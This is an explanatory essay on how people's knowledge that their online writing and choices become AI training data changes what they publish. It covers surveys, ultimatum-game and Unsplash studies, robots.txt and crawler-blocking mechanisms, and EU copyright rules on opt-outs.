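# How knowing they are training data changes what people write and do online

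## How does online writing become training data, and who knows about it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to produce text by processing enormous amounts of it, mostly from the public web. People wrote that text for other people, such as blog readers, forum members or travellers choosing a hotel. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, lawsuits, news coverage and notices from social media companies have made many of these writers aware that their words are also training data (the text, images and recorded choices from which an AI model learns). In response, some website owners block the programs that collect pages, some artists alter their images before posting them, some companies write pages for AI search engines, and a few authors write in the hope of influencing what future models learn. Developers and researchers follow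 these responses because they use the web as a record of what people think and value, and people may behave differently when they know about that record.

### The path from a blog post to a model

When a nurse publishes a thousand-word post about working nights, a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) can find the post by following links and download it. Some crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, belong to AI companies. Others belong to third parties, above all Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the public web and gives the archive away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) describes Common Crawl as the one resource central to most AI training efforts. Before downloading a page, a compliant crawler checks the site's robots.txt file, where the owner can place an opt-out signal, a machine-readable refusal of AI training.

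Developers then filter the archive. Typically, software extracts the main text from each page, identifies its language, applies rules of thumb about quality and then removes near-duplicates (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild*). C4, an influential dataset from Google, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark, so a poem in the nurse's post could disappear while the prose around it stays. For some newer datasets, developers also use a classifier, a small model that scores each page for quality. They mostly judge a text by its form, without checking whether an account like the nurse's is true. Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach assumes good form goes with good content.

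If the post survives, it goes into pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of mostly web text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token the nurse actually wrote slightly more probable. Her post is perhaps 1,300 tokens long, and FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, holds about 15 trillion, so her share is roughly one part in eleven billion. The model learns from her mostly what she has in common with thousands of other writers. One author who changes her style therefore has almost no effect on the model, at least on a subject that many others write about, but many authors changing in the same direction could affect it a good deal.

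Post-training comes afterwards and uses far less data. Developers shape the model's behaviour with example answers and people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The nurse's post has little direct part in this stage, but she may still contribute to it if she rates answers for pay or if a chatbot company trains on her conversations.

Social media platforms can train on their users' posts without a crawler, because they already hold them. Meta began training on the public posts of its adult European users in 2025. Hamburg's data protection authority (2025) told users that this covered posts, comments, photos, videos and captions, including all those from past years. It also warned them that an objection only affects future training, since current technology cannot remove the influence of old data from a model.

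### Reading a page at answer time

An AI system can also use the nurse's post without learning from it. When someone asks a chatbot how to sleep after a night shift, the system can fetch her page and the model can use the text to write its answer, without any change to the model's internal numbers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) separates AI crawlers into three kinds by purpose. OpenAI runs one of each: GPTBot gathers training data, ChatGPT-User fetches pages live for its assistant, and OAI-SearchBot builds an index for AI search.

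The effect an author can hope to have depends on whether a model trains on a page or reads it when answering a question. If the nurse corrects her post, an answer that draws on a fresh copy of the page will reflect the correction. A model that trained on the old version keeps whatever it learned until its developer retrains or replaces it. Answer-time reading can also bring her a link or a mention, while pretraining usually leaves no visible trace of her. Businesses that rewrite their pages to get cited by AI search engines are therefore mostly trying to influence answer-time reading. Artists who cloak their images and authors who hope to shape a model's values are trying to influence training. A site owner can use robots.txt for either purpose by writing a separate rule for each crawler.

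Liu and colleagues note that a page fetched for an assistant may still end up in training data if the company trains on its logs of user conversations. Companies say they do not train directly on what their search crawlers retrieve, but site owners cannot verify this.

### How many people know?

The most direct evidence on ordinary users is a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which the Gallup Institute ran for noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy organisation in a legal dispute with Meta. About 73% had heard of Meta's plan to train AI on personal data, and only 7% wanted Meta to use their data this way. Fewer users remembered Meta telling them about the plan. 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among respondents aged 16 to 30, 21% recalled hearing from Meta at all, compared with 48% of those over 60.

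The finding that almost three quarters of respondents had heard of the plan is more believable because low awareness would have helped noyb's legal argument. The organisation's claim that at least 68 million people never heard of the change applies a German result to the whole European Union. Respondents could also say they had heard of the plan without knowing that it covered their comments from ten years ago.

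The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59% of 258 published novelists surveyed in 2025 said they knew AI companies had trained models on their writing. In a survey of 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, a British body that collects royalties for writers, 77% did not know whether this had happened to them, according to Publishers Weekly. The society's members include many kinds of writer besides novelists, which probably explains part of the difference. Novelists can also check in a way that people who post on forums cannot, because The Atlantic magazine published tools for searching collections of pirated books that AI developers had used.

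Evidence that people disapprove of AI training on online writing is easier to find than evidence that they know about it. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners in 2025. Ninety per cent of the public respondents and 64% of the practitioners opposed letting companies train on copyrighted material without explicit consent. The respondents were recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages cannot be generalised to any national population. The question was also about what companies should be allowed to do, and people can have a firm view on that without suspecting that their own posts are used.

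### What people say they do, and what they do

Online discussions include people who have just found out that their writing is used as training data. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, in 1,000 communities chosen because complaints about AI were common there. A language model flagged 575,000 posts as describing some harm from AI, and labelled 8,091 of those, or 1.4%, as complaints about training without consent. The counts are rough, because a manual check found that about three in ten of the flagged posts did not describe an AI harm. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the public. A low count doesn't mean that few people know about training, because people post about what bothers them that day.

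The individual posts, which Rowe and colleagues paraphrase to protect the people who wrote them, are more informative. One user was horrified to have just learned that an AI company had been training on a whole platform's comments for two years. Another planned to leave an email provider after twenty years. A third asked whether the "anti-AI filters" that artists put on their pictures would work on lists and résumés. A fourth kept a dated log of privacy settings because app updates kept switching them back. Only the fourth user reported having done something, while the others expressed feelings, plans or questions.

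Zhang and colleagues measured the same gap between talk and action on a larger scale. They gathered 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, most of them devoted to opposing, defending or arguing about AI, and found 3,312 that proposed, shared or seriously discussed a concrete action or tool against AI, or about one post in 280. The true number is higher because the keyword search found nearly all posts about image cloaking but only about 9% of those about opting out. Better evidence comes from a smaller set of 465 discussion threads on nine tools, of which 57, about 12%, contained a claim that someone had deployed the tool. These claims may not be true, and one of the tools, GPTZero, detects AI-written text and does not protect training data.

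People sometimes don't block AI crawlers because they lack the means. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt, and many wanted to use it after reading an explanation. Yet among artists who could edit the file, fewer than 17% blocked AI crawlers. An observer may also credit an author with an opt-out that someone else chose. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) traces about three quarters of the opt-outs on its Czech and Slovak lists of websites to platforms.

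### Older evidence on people who know about the record

Reactivity is a change in behaviour that comes from knowing that someone is recording the behaviour or learning from it. The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the classic account of a closely related habit in *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1956), where he argued that people manage the impression they make differently for each audience. In the Shetland hotel where he did fieldwork, the staff rerolled used pats of butter in the kitchen and served them in the dining room as fresh. Psychologists later called the deliberate version strategic self-presentation, in which a person chooses what to show to give a particular audience a particular view of her. Reactivity is broader because it also includes responses that present nothing to an audience, such as going quiet because a machine may be collecting one's words.

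In June 2013, Edward Snowden's disclosures about the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance became front-page news. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined monthly visits to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over a 32-month period spanning the disclosures. Visits dropped by roughly a fifth, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. Penney found no similar drop in comparison groups of less sensitive articles, which makes a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic a less likely explanation. Page counts don't show who stayed away or why, and public interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Still, general publicity about surveillance seems to have been enough to reduce visits, even though nobody had told these readers that they in particular were being watched.

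A second tradition concerns reward instead of fear. In a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, that paid teaching contractors according to their pupils' test scores. The contractors taught the answers to the test questions, so the scores rose but stopped measuring what the pupils had learned. Campbell's law, as others came to call it, applies only when people have something to gain or lose. Most people who post online have no such stake in what a model learns, but a hotel owner does once guests start asking chatbots where to stay.

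*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) presents a mathematical model of platforms that learn from their users. The platform makes a proposition $Z$, such as a recommended video, and the user responds with a behaviour $B$ that follows a probability distribution $q(B \mid Z)$. The user chooses $q$ after learning how the platform's algorithm works, whereas developers commonly assume that $q$ is fixed. For instance, she might skip a post she would enjoy because one click would fill her feed with similar ones. Such behaviour can benefit the platform for a while if her interests match its own, because she is deliberately giving it hints. But the data she produces under one algorithm then do not predict what she would do under another. Switching to a signal she is not thinking about, such as how long she pauses on a post, helps only until she learns of it.

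### Selection, performance and volume

With web text, the distortion can arise in three ways, and a small example keeps them apart. Suppose a developer wants to learn from a town's public forum what its 100 residents think of a planned bypass. Let $v_i$ be resident $i$'s real opinion (1 for support, 0 for opposition), $w_i$ the opinion she expresses and $n_i$ the number of posts she writes. The developer wants the average of $v_i$. A simple count of the posts gives

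$$\frac{\sum_i n_i w_i}{\sum_i n_i}.$$

The two agree if everyone writes once and sincerely. Say that the town is split 50 to 50.

- **Selection effect:** some people withdraw from the data more than others. Twenty opponents of the bypass, who also dislike AI companies, move to a private group. Support among the remaining 80 residents appears to be 62.5%.
- **Performance effect:** those who remain write differently for the audience they expect. Ten opponents worry about who or what will read the forum, and post in favour. Apparent support is 60%.
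- **Volume effect:** a motivated author publishes far more than her share. One supporter posts fifty times, and 99 of the 149 posts now favour the bypass, or 66%.

Withdrawal does not bias the average if it is unrelated to opinion. If ten residents had left from each side, the forum would still show an even split. On the real web, withdrawal appears less neutral. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* reports that politically charged terms are over-represented in the text that remains available for training as sites restrict crawlers. In the forum example, a developer who sees only the posts and finds support somewhat above 60% cannot tell which of the three causes produced it.

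Knowing that their posts are training data does not necessarily change what people write or do. The nurse may know that her posts train AI models and not care, in which case she keeps writing as much as before and meaning the same things. Noyb's survey measured what Meta's users had heard and what they wanted, but not whether any of them posted less or wrote differently. To find that out, researchers need to compare people who know with otherwise similar people who do not. The cleanest way is to tell only some participants in an experiment that they are training an AI.

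## Do people act differently when told that they are training an AI?

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reported two experiments of this kind, both using the ultimatum game, which economists and psychologists have used since the early 1980s to measure how much people care about fairness. In the game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both players receive the proposed amounts; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make them angry, and they give up some money to punish the proposer.

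The game is very different from writing a blog post, but it suits the study of reactivity because researchers know from decades of experiments how responders play when nobody mentions AI. Responders also give up what they were offered when they reject it, so their choices are better evidence than survey answers about what they would do.

### Giving up money to train a fairer AI

For the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues recruited 217 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded four who had refreshed the page and seen both versions, leaving 110 people randomly assigned to a training group and 103 to a control group. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, each over a split of 10 dollars. The proposer was an AI in half the rounds and another participant in the other half. Offers ranged from 1 to 6 dollars, and the researchers counted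 offers of 3 dollars or less as unfair. They told the training group beforehand that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a second session within a few weeks. In every round, this group also saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The control group knew about the second session but was told nothing about training.

The training group rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01). Here t is the difference between the groups relative to the noise in the data, and p is the chance of a difference at least that large if the training notice had no effect. The researchers found no difference for fair offers (t = −0.55, p = 0.58). When they analysed the exact amounts instead of the two categories, the size of the offer affected the training group's decisions more strongly (p = 0.0018), but the overall fall in acceptance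 was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). So the people training an AI were stricter about low offers rather than more reluctant to take money in general.

Participants played for real money, but very little of it. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid the participant 5% of what she had earned in it. Each amount came up four times, so someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 24 dollars over 24 rounds, which lowered her final payment by an average of five cents. Treiman and colleagues cite other studies in which people accepted more unfair offers when the stakes were higher, so larger sums might well have shrunk the effect.

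The rejections could also have been selfish. The researchers had promised to raise the bonus from 5% to 15% in the second session. If a participant's rejections taught the AI to offer her 5 dollars instead of 3, she would earn 30 cents more whenever the round drawn for payment was one with the AI. Even someone with no interest in fairness could sensibly give up about five cents now for a good chance of 30 cents later.

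The second experiment removed this motive for some participants. One group of 127 people again trained an AI that they expected to meet. Another 107 trained an AI that only other participants would meet, and a control group of 101 heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group (t = 4.67 for the first and 4.99 for the second). The researchers found no difference between the two training groups (p = 0.69), and so no evidence that expecting to meet the AI added to the effect, though a comparison of groups this size could miss a small difference.

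This time the training groups also accepted fewer of the fair offers. The gap came mainly from offers of 4 dollars, which this research counts as fair even though they leave the proposer with 6. Perhaps some participants wanted to teach the AI to split evenly. But the first experiment showed no gap at 4 dollars, so the finding needs replication before anyone relies on it.

Treiman and colleagues caution that people who trained an AI for strangers may have hoped that strangers were doing the same for them, which would make their behaviour a kind of exchange. They propose to test this with participants who play only once and so cannot benefit from anyone else's training. The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess. An AI that learned to maximise its own earnings would respond to rejections by offering more, but one that learned to minimise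 the participant's earnings might learn something quite different from the same choices. Most participants seem to have assumed that rejecting a bad offer would discourage bad offers.

### Feeling watched, and carrying on afterwards

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's own account, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. A picture of a webcam in every round could easily have made participants feel watched, and people often behave better when they feel watched. In one experiment the researchers removed the picture, and people who were training the AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

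The check rules out the picture as the whole cause. These participants may still have felt watched, since they knew that an AI would learn from what they did. But the control group also knew that researchers were recording their choices, as in any paid study. The two groups differed in what they believed the recording was for. Removing the picture also does little to prevent another problem, which is that participants who read about AI training on every screen may guess what the study is about and act as they think the researchers want.

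The researchers then invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained an AI in the first session, which lasted about five minutes, still rejected more unfair offers than the control group two or three days later. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit. Some participants may instead have remembered how they had played and seen no reason to change, and people who accept a second invitation may differ from those who don't. Either way, telling people that the training is over may not be enough to get undistorted data from them.

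In the ultimatum game, the change looks like an improvement, since most people would rather deal with a fair AI. But GovTech reports an example from Treiman in which better behaviour makes worse training data. People who knew they were training a self-driving car might drive more carefully than usual, and the car would then learn to stop for every yellow light. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellows, this could be dangerous when the driver behind expects the car to keep going. The training data needs to show how people normally drive. The performance effect arises here even though every driver means well.

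### Whether people plan their influence

The researchers didn't ask participants in the 2024 experiments why they acted as they did. In the university's account, Kool doubts that participants felt a strong duty to make AI more ethical. He suggests that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

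Later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), gave people a reason to act against that tendency. Participants again responded to offers, but this time they were training an AI that would respond to offers from them or other participants in a follow-up session. Someone who accepted 2 dollars out of 10 would earn a little immediately and also teach the AI to accept 2 dollars, so that she could keep 8 when she made the offer. A selfish participant would therefore accept bad offers, whereas in the earlier experiments she would have rejected them.

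Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people who train an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation. The participants' choices alone can't fully settle this, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted to teach the AI to refuse low offers would also have rejected them. But few people seem to have followed the plan that would have earned them the most. This is a problem for mathematical models of strategic users, which usually assume that people work out their best response to an algorithm. It also means that developers can't predict the distortion just by working out what would benefit people.

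### How much a person has to know

Everyone in the 2023 training groups had to notice the training, because the screen mentioned it in every round. People who post online may see one notification and dismiss it. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) tested a situation closer to posting online. It varied whether participants could choose to take part in AI training, and whether they could read an explanation of how their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most of those with a choice agreed to the training, and most did not read the explanation.

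Participants who agreed without reading the explanation played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behaviour, so a longer privacy notice would probably not change behaviour any more than a short one.

The researchers conclude that telling people about training changes the data only when people engage with the information. This is plausible, but participants chose whether to read the explanation, and those who read it may also care more about unfair offers. Part of the difference could therefore come from who the readers were rather than what they read. To separate these causes, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen group read the explanation and test whether they understood it.

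Even with that reservation, the result changes how to read surveys of awareness. About 73% of noyb's respondents had heard of Meta's plan, but having heard of it is closer to agreeing without reading than to studying an explanation. If the experiment is a good guide, many people who count as aware in such a survey go on posting as before. The few who looked into the plan may change what they post, and the dataset then mixes the two kinds of behaviour without labelling which is which.

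### One contributor among millions

Ultimatum game players who read that their choices train an AI can easily think those choices matter a good deal. The economists Victor Klockmann, Alicia von Schenk and Marie Claire Villeval have studied how people's choices change as their stake and influence vary. They used dictator games, in which one player decides how much money each side gets and the other has no say. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (2022), participants' choices trained an algorithm, whose later choices affected the earnings of future participants. Participants who knew this chose more equal splits, but only when the algorithm's choices could harm them as well as future participants.

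This seems to contradict the ultimatum experiments, where people made the same sacrifice for strangers as for themselves, but the difference may lie in the games. Rejecting an insulting offer costs a few cents at most and satisfies a wish to punish that many people have anyway. A generous dictator gives away money she could have kept and gets nothing in return. If this explains the difference, knowing that they are training an AI strengthens an impulse people already have but does not make them more public-spirited in general. That would fit Kool's remark about natural tendencies, although nobody seems to have tested it by comparing the two games directly.

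In *Artificial Intelligence, Distributional Fairness, and Pivotality* (2025), the same economists varied how much each person's decisions counted in the algorithm's training. People chose more selfishly when their decisions counted less, and algorithms trained on those decisions favoured selfish choices too. The economists could not explain the increase in selfishness by changes in what participants stood to gain, or by the algorithm's effects on others. They attribute it to diluted responsibility. When training data come from many people, each can excuse a selfish choice by telling herself that her contribution makes no difference.

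A web author is much more like these participants than like the ultimatum players. The nurse's post about night shifts makes up about one part in eleven billion of a large pretraining dataset. She cannot trace anything a model does back to her post, and she is unlikely to expect that the way she wrote it will lead a model to harm her. So these experiments give little reason to expect that the average post has become fairer or kinder since people learned about AI training, and some reason to fear that it has become less so. Applying this to writing is still a guess, because the participants were dividing money, and most posts don't involve a choice between one's own gain and someone else's.

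Whether a small share really is an excuse depends on how many people the model affects. Suppose that a model trained entirely on considerate behaviour would be worth $b$ to each of its $M$ users, and that $N$ people contribute equally to its training. One person who behaves considerately then adds roughly

$$\frac{M b}{N}$$

to the users' total benefit. If her share is one in a million but the model has a million users, the two numbers cancel out and she adds as much as if she alone had trained a model for one user. People make a similar argument for voting in large elections. The formula assumes that influence adds up evenly, which real training does not guarantee, but it shows that a tiny share need not mean a negligible effect. The participants who became more selfish were probably responding to how responsible they felt, and a web author is likely to feel even less responsible than they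 did.

A person who writes one of the few pages on a rare disease or a village dialect may supply much of what a model can learn about that subject. Other authors believe they have influence, rightly or not, and that belief may be enough to change what they write. A few now write for future models on purpose, sometimes considering how moral they appear, but they are an unusual group, and experiments on ordinary participants cannot show how many of them there are.

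### Music players and job interviews

Personalised recommendation is the opposite case, because one person's behaviour decides much of what the system shows her. According to GovTech, Treiman's research began with her own habit of deliberately swiping past some videos on social media so that the algorithm would show her fewer like them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues published a mathematical model of such users in 2023 and tested the idea in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024).

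Cen and colleagues built a music player and told some participants that its algorithm chose songs mainly based on their likes and dislikes, and others that it chose songs mainly based on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Only the description of the algorithm differed, so the songs do not explain the difference. The researchers also varied how much participants' actions affected what they would get later. From the responses to those incentives, they concluded that participants were not pressing the buttons mainly to please them. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they adapted their behaviour to algorithms in everyday life.

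The music experiment and the ultimatum game show that people change their behaviour for different reasons. Listeners acted for their own benefit and soon heard the result, while ultimatum players in the second experiment of 2023 acted for people they would never meet. Someone writing an ordinary blog post gets no quick reward and no reminder that an AI is learning from it. A developer should therefore expect strong adaptation in clicks and likes on a personalised platform and much weaker adaptation in ordinary public writing, so the figure of 1.9 should not be carried over from one to the other.

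People also change their behavior when an AI assesses them, which is easy to confuse with the effect of training one. *AI Assessment Changes Human Behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI would assess them, for instance as job applicants, presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers trace this to a common belief that AI systems value analytical qualities most. The effect weakened when they prompted people to question that belief.

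The study by Goergen and colleagues is weak evidence about how people act when they know they are producing training data. Applicants in such a study want a good assessment, so they tailor their answers to what they think the judge likes, whether or not they believe the AI will learn from them. People whose posts become training data get no assessment and usually no reply. The two situations can also push people in different directions. Applicants played down their feelings, while the ultimatum players acted on theirs, if the usual explanation of why people reject offers is right.

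Writing for AI screeners may affect the training data that comes from some parts of the web. A professional profile can reach an AI system that screens applicants and also end up in a training dataset, and its author may have written every line with the screening in mind. If many people do this, models will learn from profiles in which people appear more analytical than they are. This distortion would have little to do with whether people know about training, so telling them that their profiles were exempt from it would not help.

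### Photographers whose pictures became training data

People who publish online can stop supplying data more easily than people in an experiment can. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied contributors to Unsplash, a free stock-image website with about 6 million photographs and illustrations. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash launched an AI research programme and released a dataset of 25,000 images that companies could use commercially. The researchers could compare how contributors with pictures in the dataset behaved before and after the release with how other contributors did.

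Economists call this design a natural experiment because the event, rather than a researcher, divided people into groups. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, an article from Esade, the business school of one of the researchers, notes that the two groups had behaved similarly before the release. The researchers could therefore use the unaffected contributors' later behaviour to estimate what the affected ones would have done without the release. For example, if both groups had been uploading ten pictures a month, and the affected group fell to six while the other stayed at ten, the estimated effect would be a 40% fall.

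The actual estimate was about that size. Contributors with pictures in the release uploaded around 40% fewer new images than comparable contributors, and they were also more likely to leave Unsplash altogether. The reaction was stronger among professionals and among people with many pictures in the release. According to Esade, affected photographers were also three times as likely to join Unsplash+, the platform's paid service, which explicitly keeps images out of AI training. This is the best clue to their motive, because photographers who had merely lost interest in Unsplash would have had little reason to join its paid service.

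Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, and the researchers found no significant change in what they uploaded there, so they had not simply moved their new work from one website to the other. The Instagram result also counts against the Covid-19 pandemic as an explanation. The released pictures were nature photographs, and they were released in the pandemic's first summer, when travel restrictions may have kept landscape photographers at home. But photographers with fewer new pictures would probably have posted less on Instagram too.

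The release affected what a model could learn from the images less than it affected their number. Esade reports that over three years it lowered the variety of new images by around 4% and raised repetition among them by 2.5%. Most of this came from a change in who was contributing, and little came from remaining photographers taking different pictures. In the terms of the bypass example, this was a selection effect with hardly any performance effect. The effect may be small because many photographers take similar pictures, so losing one photographer's sunsets leaves plenty of others. A developer who needs unusual images would notice the loss sooner.

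The weakest link in the argument is awareness, because the researchers inferred it and did not measure it. Some simple arithmetic shows how much awareness the result requires. Let $a$ be the share of affected photographers who knew about the release and $r$ the average fraction by which these people cut their uploads. If those who did not know carried on as before, and both kinds had uploaded equally often, then

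$$a \times r = 0.4.$$

If knowing about the AI programme caused the whole fall in uploads, at least 40% of the affected photographers must have known, because nobody can cut uploads by more than 100%. If 80% knew, they cut their uploads by half on average. Both figures are possible for keen photographers who follow news about the platform, but even 40% is high for people who may never have received a personal notice. If fewer knew, something else must have contributed to the fall. Members of the comparison group could also read about the programme, and if some of them uploaded less as a result, the true effect is larger than the estimate.

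The study also doesn't show what the photographers objected to, because the researchers did not ask them. They might have disliked AI training, commercial use of their work without payment, or how Unsplash made the decision. A similar release of pictures for some other commercial purpose would help isolate the effect of AI training, but Unsplash did not provide one.

Fear of being replaced is unlikely to explain the first reaction, because in 2020 no widely available program could generate a convincing stock photograph from a sentence. Uploads fell more steeply after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators reached the public. By then a photographer might have stopped uploading because she now understood what the dataset was for, or because she expected to compete with generators trained on pictures like hers. Competition alone would have discouraged photographers in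 both groups, so the widening gap between them suggests that having one's own pictures in the dataset still mattered.

The photographers and the ultimatum players responded in almost opposite ways. The players kept supplying data but changed what it contained, and most agreed to train the AI even when the later experiment let them decline. The photographers changed their pictures little but supplied fewer of them. One reason may be that a responder can express a wish about how an AI should behave by rejecting an offer, while a photographer can't express this through a landscape and can do little to object except withhold the picture. Writers can use a text to send a message to a model, and they can also decide not to publish it.

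Photographers who withheld pictures from Unsplash also lost the human viewers those pictures would have had there. Those who joined Unsplash+ could keep publishing while keeping new work out of AI training. Owners of independent websites can try to do the same without moving their work, by leaving their pages open to readers and asking AI crawlers to stay away.

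## How do websites refuse AI crawlers, and what does refusal remove?

The most common way to refuse AI crawlers is robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website. The format dates from 1994, long before anyone trained chatbots, and site owners first used it to keep disruptive robots away. If the nurse who writes about night shifts ran her own website, her file might look like this:

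```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

The first line names the crawler that the next rule applies to, OpenAI's GPTBot. With `Disallow: /`, the nurse asks GPTBot not to fetch any address that begins with a slash, which covers her whole site. The line `User-agent: *` starts a second group of rules, for all crawlers that don't have their own group, and with `Disallow: /drafts/` she asks them to skip one folder. The last line is a Content Signal. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, introduced this convention in 2025 so that site owners could state how a page may be used after a crawler has fetched it. The nurse allows search engines to index her pages but refuses AI training.

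A crawler with its own group follows that group and ignores the general one. Anthropic's ClaudeBot has no group in this file, so it may fetch everything except the drafts. The owner uses only the Content Signal to ask Anthropic not to train on the pages. An owner who relies on `Disallow` lines alone has to know the name of every crawler she wants to refuse and add new ones as they appear.

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, is a third format. TDM stands for text and data mining, the term in European copyright law for the automated analysis of large amounts of content. A site owner can put the reservation in a separate file, in the header that a server sends with a page, or in a tag inside the page. In the five countries that Marcin Lawenda examined for *Who sets the consent signal?*, TDMRep was the main mechanism for at most 1.73% of opt-outs.

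### Requests and blocks

Robots.txt rules, Content Signals and TDMRep are requests, and a crawler that ignores them still gets the page. To enforce a refusal, a site has to withhold the page. Its server, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands between the server and the visitor, checks the name a program gives or the network address it comes from, and sends programs it wants to block an error message instead of the text. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new sites whether to block AI crawlers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Cloudflare planned to block training crawlers and AI agents by default on new sites' pages with advertising from 15 September 2026.

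Blocking by name fails when a crawler gives a false one. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its crawler. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it benefits from such findings, but crawlers can give false names whether or not Perplexity did. Engineers are developing Web Bot Auth, which lets a crawler sign its requests cryptographically so that a site can check who operates it. A dishonest operator could still leave its requests unsigned and pose as an ordinary reader. Chowdhury also points out that no exchange between a crawler and a server can control what a company does with a page after fetching it.

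Since most refusals are requests, their effect depends on whether crawlers comply. Liu and colleagues recorded how crawlers behaved on websites the researchers controlled. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file but ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that third parties ran for AI assistants, only one read and followed the file, and 20 never requested it.

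Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that compliance differed by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. Some of the apparent violations came from other programs using an AI crawler's name. The two teams' results are compatible if the best-known AI companies mostly obey robots.txt when gathering training data, while many smaller operators and some live-fetching crawlers do not. In that case, a request in robots.txt removes a page from the training data of the more careful developers but leaves it available to the rest.

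Site owners can face a poor choice even when a crawler obeys their rules. Liu and colleagues observed Meta using the same crawler names to gather training data and to fetch pages while its assistant answered a question, so an owner could not refuse one and permit the other. Google's search crawler also supplies some of the company's AI products, and few businesses can do without a place in Google's search results.

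### What EU law requires

In the European Union, a request to a crawler can have legal consequences. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial AI developer, copy it for text and data mining. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online content. Under Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose AI models must find these reservations and respect them.

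What counts as a valid reservation is less clear. The five countries in Lawenda's study wrote Article 4(3) into national law in different words. German law recognises only machine-readable reservations for online works, the Polish text also requires metadata, and the Slovak text prescribes no form. Courts have disagreed too. A court in Amsterdam ruled that a robots.txt file that disallowed only certain AI crawlers was not enough, whereas the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

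In Hamburg, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled an image dataset for AI training. The regional court suggested that a statement in ordinary language might be machine-readable, and the appeal court called the question disputed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 but had not ruled by October. By then, the EU's Court of Justice had also not answered a Hungarian court's more basic question of whether training a language model involves copying at all, and whether Article 4 applies to it.

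The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted opt-out formats in the winter of 2025–26 but had not published one by October 2026. Until it does, careful developers have to look for opt-outs in several formats, and site owners have to guess which formats a court would accept.

### The unfinished IETF standard

A common format could come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, including robots.txt. It set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025 and expected to finish that year. When the group asked for final comments in September, several participants objected to its whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains their main point, that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, so an owner who refuses "AI" might unintentionally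 refuse search, translation or tools for blind readers. The group decided instead to describe what a developer uses a page for.

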